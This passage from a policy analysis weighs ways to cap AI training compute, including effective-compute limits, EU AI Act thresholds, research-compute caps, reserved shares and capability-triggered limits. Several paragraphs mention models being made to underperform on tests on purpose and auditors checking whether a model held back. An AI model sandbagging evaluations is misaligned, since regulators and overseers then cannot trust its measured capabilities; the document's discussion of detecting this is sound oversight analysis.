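All these uses of compute can be added up for a hypothetical student with 20 billion parameters. Suppose a recipe three years older than the student's would need 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach the same score. The student trains on 10 trillion tokens, including the 2 trillion synthetic tokens from the earlier example. Its reinforcement learning uses 1 trillion tokens of attempts. The teacher has 200 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens.

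| Item added to the count | FLOP | Running total | Apparent multiplier | Implied yearly gain | Does a cap on the student's run count it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 20× | 2.7× | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 18× | 2.6× | Yes, if it covers post-training |
| Data generation | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 8× | 2.0× | No |
| One tenth of the teacher's training | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 5× | 1.7× | No |
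| The rest of the teacher's training | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.1× | 1.05× | No |

Counting a tenth of the teacher's compute would be fair if the teacher had ten equally important uses. If this student were its only use, all of that compute would count, and almost no saving would remain. The table does not account for longer thinking. If longer thinking accounts for a threefold gain in the student's score, the old recipe needs only about a third as much compute to match the student's short answers, and every multiplier falls to about a third.

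A regulator estimating what a complying developer can build should use the multiplier of 18, provided the teacher is available. But the teacher's run took 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 0.2 OOM schedule has permitted the student's run since 2022 but would not permit the teacher's until 2028, so nobody could have built this student yet if everyone had followed the schedule.

### How much of the threefold gain is real

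The conventional threefold figure probably includes little compute moved outside the counted training run, because it predates reasoning models and excludes post-training. Some of the models behind it may have learned from larger ones, but Epoch AI notes that some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find fast progress. The forum comment on open data, an informal analysis of a few model families, claims a compute saving of more than tenfold without either on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning.

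Evidence on pre-training at a fixed budget suggests gains of 1.5-fold to 2.2-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is 37% to 72% of a threefold gain, and this share is the most likely to be a real saving. The remaining 28% to 63% is an upper limit on displacement, because methods that help only in larger runs could explain most or all of it. No published study separates displacement from the effect of these methods, and the fixed-budget evidence comes largely from very small models.

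Displacement matters more for recent models. If the estimate of sixfold a year for 2023 to 2025 includes the whole threefold gain from longer thinking, that gain contributes about 1.6-fold a year, and removing it leaves about 3.8-fold a year. Distillation and synthetic data could lower the figure further. Displacement could distort Scher's catch-up rates more, because they follow the models with the least counted training compute. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher argues that reasoning training should count as algorithmic progress, as the Transformer does, but accepts that trading training compute for inference compute may make some comparisons improper.

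These estimates all describe a period without a cap. A binding cap would give developers a stronger reason to move compute out of the final run.

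## Ways to write a cap that takes efficiency gains into account

A plain growth cap limits only physical compute, the C in E = C × A. A regulator who wants tighter control of effective compute can include the efficiency multiplier, A, in the measured total, lower the limit on C as A rises, or slow the research that raises A. The regulator can also respond to what finished models can do instead of regulating either factor. The table compares these rules, assuming efficiency would otherwise triple each year and permitted growth is 0.2 OOM a year.

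| Rule | Acts on | What the regulator has to measure | Yearly growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain growth cap on each run | C | FLOP in the run | 4.75× |
| Growth cap on effective compute | C × A | FLOP in the run and the efficiency of its recipe | 1.58× if the measurement is right |
| Physical limit that falls each year | C | FLOP in the run and the field's yearly efficiency gain | 1.58× if the estimate is right |
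| Growth cap on all research and training compute | C and the growth of A | FLOP across each company | 2.2× to 2.9× in the long run |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety work | C and A | The purpose of each company's computing | A one-time loss, then growth much as before |
| Only older AI models may do AI research | Growth of A | Which models work on which projects | Unknown, with the largest reduction when progress is fast |
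| Limits that respond to test scores | E, through its results | Capabilities of all models, including unreleased ones | Close to the regulator's target, after a delay |

### Counting efficiency in the limit

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* takes the most direct approach, with a measure that Nardo calls the effective training footprint. Developers start with the FLOP used in training and add the footprint of any existing model they continue training. If they combine several models into one system, they add the models' footprints together. If a major algorithmic innovation cuts the compute needed for a given score, they multiply the total by the same factor. For example, if a developer fine-tunes a 10²⁴-FLOP model with another 10²³ FLOP, using a method that cuts compute threefold in both stages, the footprint is 3.3 × 10²⁴.

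Adding inherited compute to a model's total stops developers from splitting one large run into a chain of small ones. It doesn't clearly cover distillation, because a student can start from random parameters instead of its teacher's. Suppose a student takes 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train but performs as well as a model trained with an older recipe on 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A multiplier based on the student's score would put its footprint at the higher figure, which already includes whatever it gained from the teacher. Adding the teacher's training compute would count that gain twice.

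A rule that counts only "major" improvements also misses the gains from smaller ones. If efficiency triples each year and half of that gain (on a logarithmic scale) comes from improvements too small to count, effective compute grows 2.7-fold a year (1.58 × √3) under a rule meant to allow 1.58-fold growth.

To close that gap, the regulator would have to know every method a run used and how much compute each one saved. Companies keep such details secret. The regulator could train the company's recipe and a reference recipe side by side, but this would take the company's code and a lot of compute. The measured savings would also depend on the reference recipe and the size of the comparison, since some methods save far more in large runs. Each company would have a reason to lobby for a reference that made its own savings look small.

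Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, advise regulators not to use effective compute for now. They point out that researchers don't agree on the performance measure or on when in a model's life to apply it. Prediction error is easy to check and changes smoothly, but it is about as remote from real-world harm as training compute is. Benchmark scores are closer to harm, but they can jump unexpectedly and depend on how the tester prompts the model, and a developer can make a model underperform on purpose. Disclosing effective compute is also a problem, because anyone who knows the model's physical compute can divide one by the other and learn how good the company's algorithms are.

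Timing may matter even more for a cap. A developer can calculate physical compute before a run starts, but can only forecast effective compute until there is a model to test. The regulator might therefore discover a violation only after the dangerous model exists. Heim and Koessler still consider effective compute a promising measure, and think it suits internal use by companies, such as deciding when a model in training needs new safety tests.

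Commenters on Nardo's proposal suggested a cap that wouldn't require companies to reveal their methods. The regulator would limit physical compute but adjust the limit using a basket of benchmarks, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. This would require only models' scores and training compute. But a single adjustment for the whole field would give everyone the same physical limit, so a company whose algorithms are twice as efficient as its rivals' would get twice the effective compute.

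### Lowering the physical limit

The EU's AI Act already provides for adjusting a compute threshold as algorithms improve. Companies may train models above the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but doing so triggers extra duties, such as testing the models and reporting serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission must amend the threshold when developments such as algorithmic improvements make this necessary "to reflect the state of the art". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the Act gives no formula for these changes.

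It is unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall. If efficiency triples each year, a threshold that marked some capability in August 2024 would have had to fall to 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP by August 2026 to keep marking it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ FLOP, 90 times that figure. Heim and Koessler read the Act as referring to the most advanced models at any given time, and on that reading the threshold should rise as those models get larger.

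They also give reasons unrelated to the frontier for raising a threshold. Regulators may learn that models of a certain size are harmless, or society may get better at coping with them. Better algorithms also let less wealthy developers train models that once only large companies could afford. Lowering the threshold would keep it tied to a fixed capability but put legal duties on many more startups and universities. In their view, the rate of efficiency gains is only an upper limit on how fast a threshold might need to fall. These arguments are weaker for a cap meant to keep a specific dangerous capability out of reach, because more developers would come within range of it and the regulator would have to stop them all.

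So far, the political pressure in Europe has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on local firms, Bertuzzi reported in July 2025 in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Reviewing the threshold was one of the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April the Commission had still not committed to a change, even though observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10²⁵. The Commission gained enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on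 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

An automatic rule would avoid some of this delay. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold set one order of magnitude below the largest existing run. That threshold would depend on C but not A, so under a growth cap it would rise by 0.2 OOM a year however fast algorithms improved.

The Act is more useful as a model for what to count. Recital 111, an explanatory passage, includes the compute for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data. This can double the total for a student model that learns partly from text written by a larger model. Heim and Koessler preferred to count only pre-training, partly because, in the cases they knew, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute and at most about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Reinforcement learning has since grown too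 much for that argument to hold, and a cap that left it out would miss an increasing share of training compute.

Proposed treaties start from very different limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists thresholds of 10²¹ FLOP from Miotti and Wasil, 10²³ from Bilge, 10²⁴ from Trager and colleagues, and 10²⁵ from the campaign group PauseAI, and notes that thresholds in such proposals are expected to be revised as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples each year at every scale, then in a little over eight years a run of 10²¹ FLOP will match a run of 10²⁵ FLOP today.

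The draft international agreement that Forethought discusses would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and restrict some research, so it would limit both compute and gains in algorithmic efficiency. Today's largest known run used about 500 times as much compute as the cap allows. If efficiency triples each year, a run at the cap would match that run in under six years. If the restrictions halved the growth rate of efficiency, this would take about eleven years. Catch-up progress could shorten both periods, because developers can learn from existing models of that size.

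Restricting research is harder than restricting large training runs. About half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue could have been developed on eight H100s, so inspectors would have to watch researchers and publications as well as data centres. The main argument for restricting research is that no practical compute limit would stop projects that small.

### Limiting the compute behind new methods

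A less intrusive way to slow the growth of A is to limit the compute that companies use for research. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof proposes a hard cap on each company's total annual compute for research and development. Below the cap, a progressive tax would apply to companies above a certain size. A separate limit on single training runs would serve as a backstop.

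The backstop matters because final runs take only about a tenth of research compute. Without it, a company could put its whole yearly allowance into one run ten times the usual size, which equals five years of growth at 0.2 OOM a year. The backstop also takes effect immediately, whereas reducing the number of experiments slows progress only after some time.

In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, effective compute would grow 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold a year if the research cap rose by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. The model assumes that research needs growing compute, and the evidence for that is mixed.

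A cap fixes the amount of compute and leaves its cost uncertain, while a tax does the reverse. As A rises, each FLOP becomes more valuable, so under a tax companies will pay for more of them. The essay describes this as a useful way to relieve pressure, even though the tax restrains companies less over time. A regulator trying to limit effective compute would have to raise the rate repeatedly.

Research compute is harder to measure than the compute used in a single training run. A company can label research compute as serving customers, split itself into several legal entities or buy synthetic data from another firm. The essay proposes counting any compute that a company controls and whose results benefit its research, including failed runs. Companies already track their chips closely, and an inspector could check the total by subtracting the compute that serves customers from the compute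 a company owns. This check fails if the company misreports how much compute serves customers. A very large training run is harder to disguise, which is another reason for the backstop.

Limits on individual companies also restrict the leaders more than their followers, who can catch up by using published research. According to a footnote in the essay, slowing the whole field might require a limit on its combined compute. The essay also suggests raising a company's research cap if the company can show that it will manage faster progress safely, which would give companies a commercial reason to pay for safety research.

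### Reserving compute for customers and safety work

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes minimum shares of compute for certain uses instead of an absolute limit. Leading American companies would use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for improving their models. A customer share of 100% would amount to a pause, although companies could stockpile training data beforehand and people would still find ways to run models more cheaply.

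The publication rule addresses the difficulty of separating safety research from capabilities research. Much research serves both purposes, and companies know far more about it than an auditor does. If a company has to publish the code and results, it funds any capabilities research it passes off as safety research, while its competitors share the benefit. But companies may then keep their best algorithms out of safety experiments, making the experiments less relevant. The group would therefore start the safety share at about 5%, allow some redactions and raise the share once the arrangement works.

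Companies could also disguise research as customer use of their models. An outside firm could use a company's model to write synthetic data or attempt training problems, then send the best results back to the company. The proposal would bar companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data, and would place auditors inside each company to check. These rules would close much of the loophole left by a cap on single training runs.

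To estimate the effect, the group assumes that the rule starts when AI can fully automate software engineering, and that published safety work helps capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. The group says most of the extra time from fixed shares comes at relatively low levels of capability. It would prefer to gain the time later, when the risks are greater and AI systems can do more of the safety research.

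A fixed share would only delay growth in effective compute. Suppose a company has to cut training and capabilities research from half its compute to the equivalent of a tenth. Its final training run would be five times smaller. Its algorithms would also end up about three times less efficient than they would have been, according to the model of Whitfill and colleagues with r at 0.68. Together, these reductions would make effective compute about 15 times lower, which is one year of growth on the uncapped trend. After that, effective compute would grow as before if the company's total compute did. This calculation leaves out automated research, which would increase the effect of losing compute. To slow growth for longer, the regulator would have to keep lowering the shares.

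Another of the group's options would limit automated research directly. Companies could use an AI system for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise by about 14 points a year, so the permitted models would be about 10 points behind. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. If they are right, that lag would cut the benefit by a factor of about 2.5. With the smaller gains in METR's survey, the factor would be 1.2 to 1.6.

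The rule would matter much more if research sped up. If software efficiency doubled every month, it would grow 512-fold in nine months, and the systems doing the research would have to predate that gain. The AI Futures Project accordingly finds that this rule allows faster progress than minimum shares at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. People who doubt that AI research will accelerate have less reason to oppose the rule, because they should expect it to impose little burden. Auditors would still have to decide what counts as AI research, and exceptions for testing and safety work would make that harder.

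### Adjusting the limit to test results

The AI Futures Project would also adjust the minimum shares according to measured capability, using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index but with more weight on dangerous skills. If models improved too fast, companies would have to reserve more compute for other uses. The regulator wouldn't need to know whether the improvement came from larger runs, better algorithms or distillation.

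The same method works for a growth cap. If capability should rise by T a year but has risen by M, the regulator multiplies the permitted growth in compute by

exp((T − M) ÷ k)

where k is the return to compute. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, k is about 0.168, and capability would rise about 0.37 a year under a cap of 0.2 OOM. A target of 0.30 would require multiplying the growth factor by about 0.65, from 1.58 to roughly 1.0, which is nearly a freeze. If the value of k is wrong, the next measurement will show capability off target and the regulator can correct the cap. A limit based on an assumed efficiency gain has no such check.

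But the correction comes late. With yearly tests, models could gain 14 points at the current pace before the regulator noticed. A company might also keep its best model unreleased, so auditors would need access to internal systems. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler would use capability tests only after training compute has identified the models that deserve attention. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also rejects tests as the primary threshold, because they can't cover every risk from an advanced system.

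Companies would have a strong reason to make their models look weaker than they are. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect this by training a model further on the tested skills, to see whether it had been holding back, and by using AI systems to search the company's research records. Private tests would also help. A commenter on Nardo's proposal pointed out another weakness, that a limit on known benchmarks would encourage developers to move into areas without any. The commenter suggested adding tests for each new area and starting from what existing language models could do there.

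The group's preferred rule would limit risk directly, for instance to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by several independent assessors. A company could then progress faster if it made its systems safer. But nobody can check a risk estimate the way they can check a FLOP count. The group also acknowledges that companies would pressure the assessors to give favourable answers, and that a hostile government could use the process to punish a company it disliked.

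### The case for a plain FLOP cap

These difficulties are the main argument for leaving efficiency out of the cap. *Keep the Future Human* argues that rivals will trust a limit only if it is hard and as unambiguous as possible, and proposes a cap on the computation that goes into a neural network. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that a developer can calculate a run's FLOP in advance and outsiders can verify the figure afterwards. Heim and Koessler add that a company renting out chips could confirm the figure without revealing the developer's methods. The limit is also the same for everyone, which makes favouritism easier to spot.

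Training compute figures now come mostly from the companies themselves, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and there is no agreed standard for calculating them. Heim and Koessler don't think the exact method matters much while compute grows fourfold a year. It matters more under a cap that rises by only 0.2 OOM a year, where undercounting a run by a sixth would let a developer exceed the limit by 20%, or almost five months of growth. That error is still small and an inspector can correct it, whereas mistaking a sixfold annual efficiency gain for a threefold one doubles the error in effective compute every year.

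A plain cap sets no limit on how capable the best model may become, but it still cuts yearly growth in effective compute about 3.2-fold compared with the trend. The regulator doesn't have to know the efficiency gain to apply it. How much time the cap gains depends on who complies. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped entirely, so a purely American rule could gain roughly a year before the United States lost its lead. An international rule could gain years or even decades.

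### Unused chips and sudden jumps

Chips and algorithms keep improving under a cap, but developers are not allowed to use them in larger runs. If the cap ends or someone breaks it, a much larger run becomes possible at once. People in the field call this gap between permitted and possible training an overhang. According to felipecalerof, an overhang also makes a cap harder to enforce, because the forbidden capability becomes easier to reach and the reward for cheating grows. A short pause that ends before AI becomes dangerous might not lengthen the period when extra time is most useful, and a rebound during that period could shorten it.

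The size of the jump when the cap ends depends on how many chips developers buy while it is in force. After five years under the 0.2 OOM cap, the largest permitted run would be about 310 times smaller than on the fivefold trend. If developers had kept buying chips at the trend's pace and used them all once the cap ended, capability would rise by about nine-tenths of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on Ho and colleagues' scale. If the stock of chips had grown only 2.5-fold a year, developers could train runs about ten times the permitted size, and capability would rise by a little over a third of that difference. The new models would be no more capable than models would have been without the cap, but society would have far less time to adjust to the jump.

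Rules that offset efficiency gains make the problem worse. If effective compute may grow only 0.2 OOM a year while efficiency triples each year, the largest permitted run after five years is 243 times smaller than under the plain cap. Ending the rule would bring a jump of 1.2 to 1.8 times the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Minimum shares have a similar drawback, because a company that had used 5% of its chips to improve its models could use all of them when the rule ended, a twentyfold increase. The AI Futures Project describes such spare compute as dry tinder. For an international agreement, it proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", under which the chips would be destroyed if the deal ended.

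The overhang could be smaller for two reasons. First, a cap that rises each year lets developers use some of the new chips. Because the 0.2 OOM schedule slightly outpaces chip performance per dollar, the overhang would come mainly from extra spending. Second, developers who can't use more chips for training may buy fewer, and felipecalerof notes that lower demand over several years would slow the improvement of chips. But demand for AI services could keep purchases high, and many of the chips that serve customers can also train models. One commenter on Nardo's proposal accepted that an overhang would form but argued that stopping people from exploiting it could still be easier than making advanced AI safe on a very short schedule.

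The regulator could also write the rule so that the cap ends gradually. If the limit rose tenfold each year after the cap ended, developers would need about two and a half years to work through a 310-fold backlog, even if no new backlog formed.
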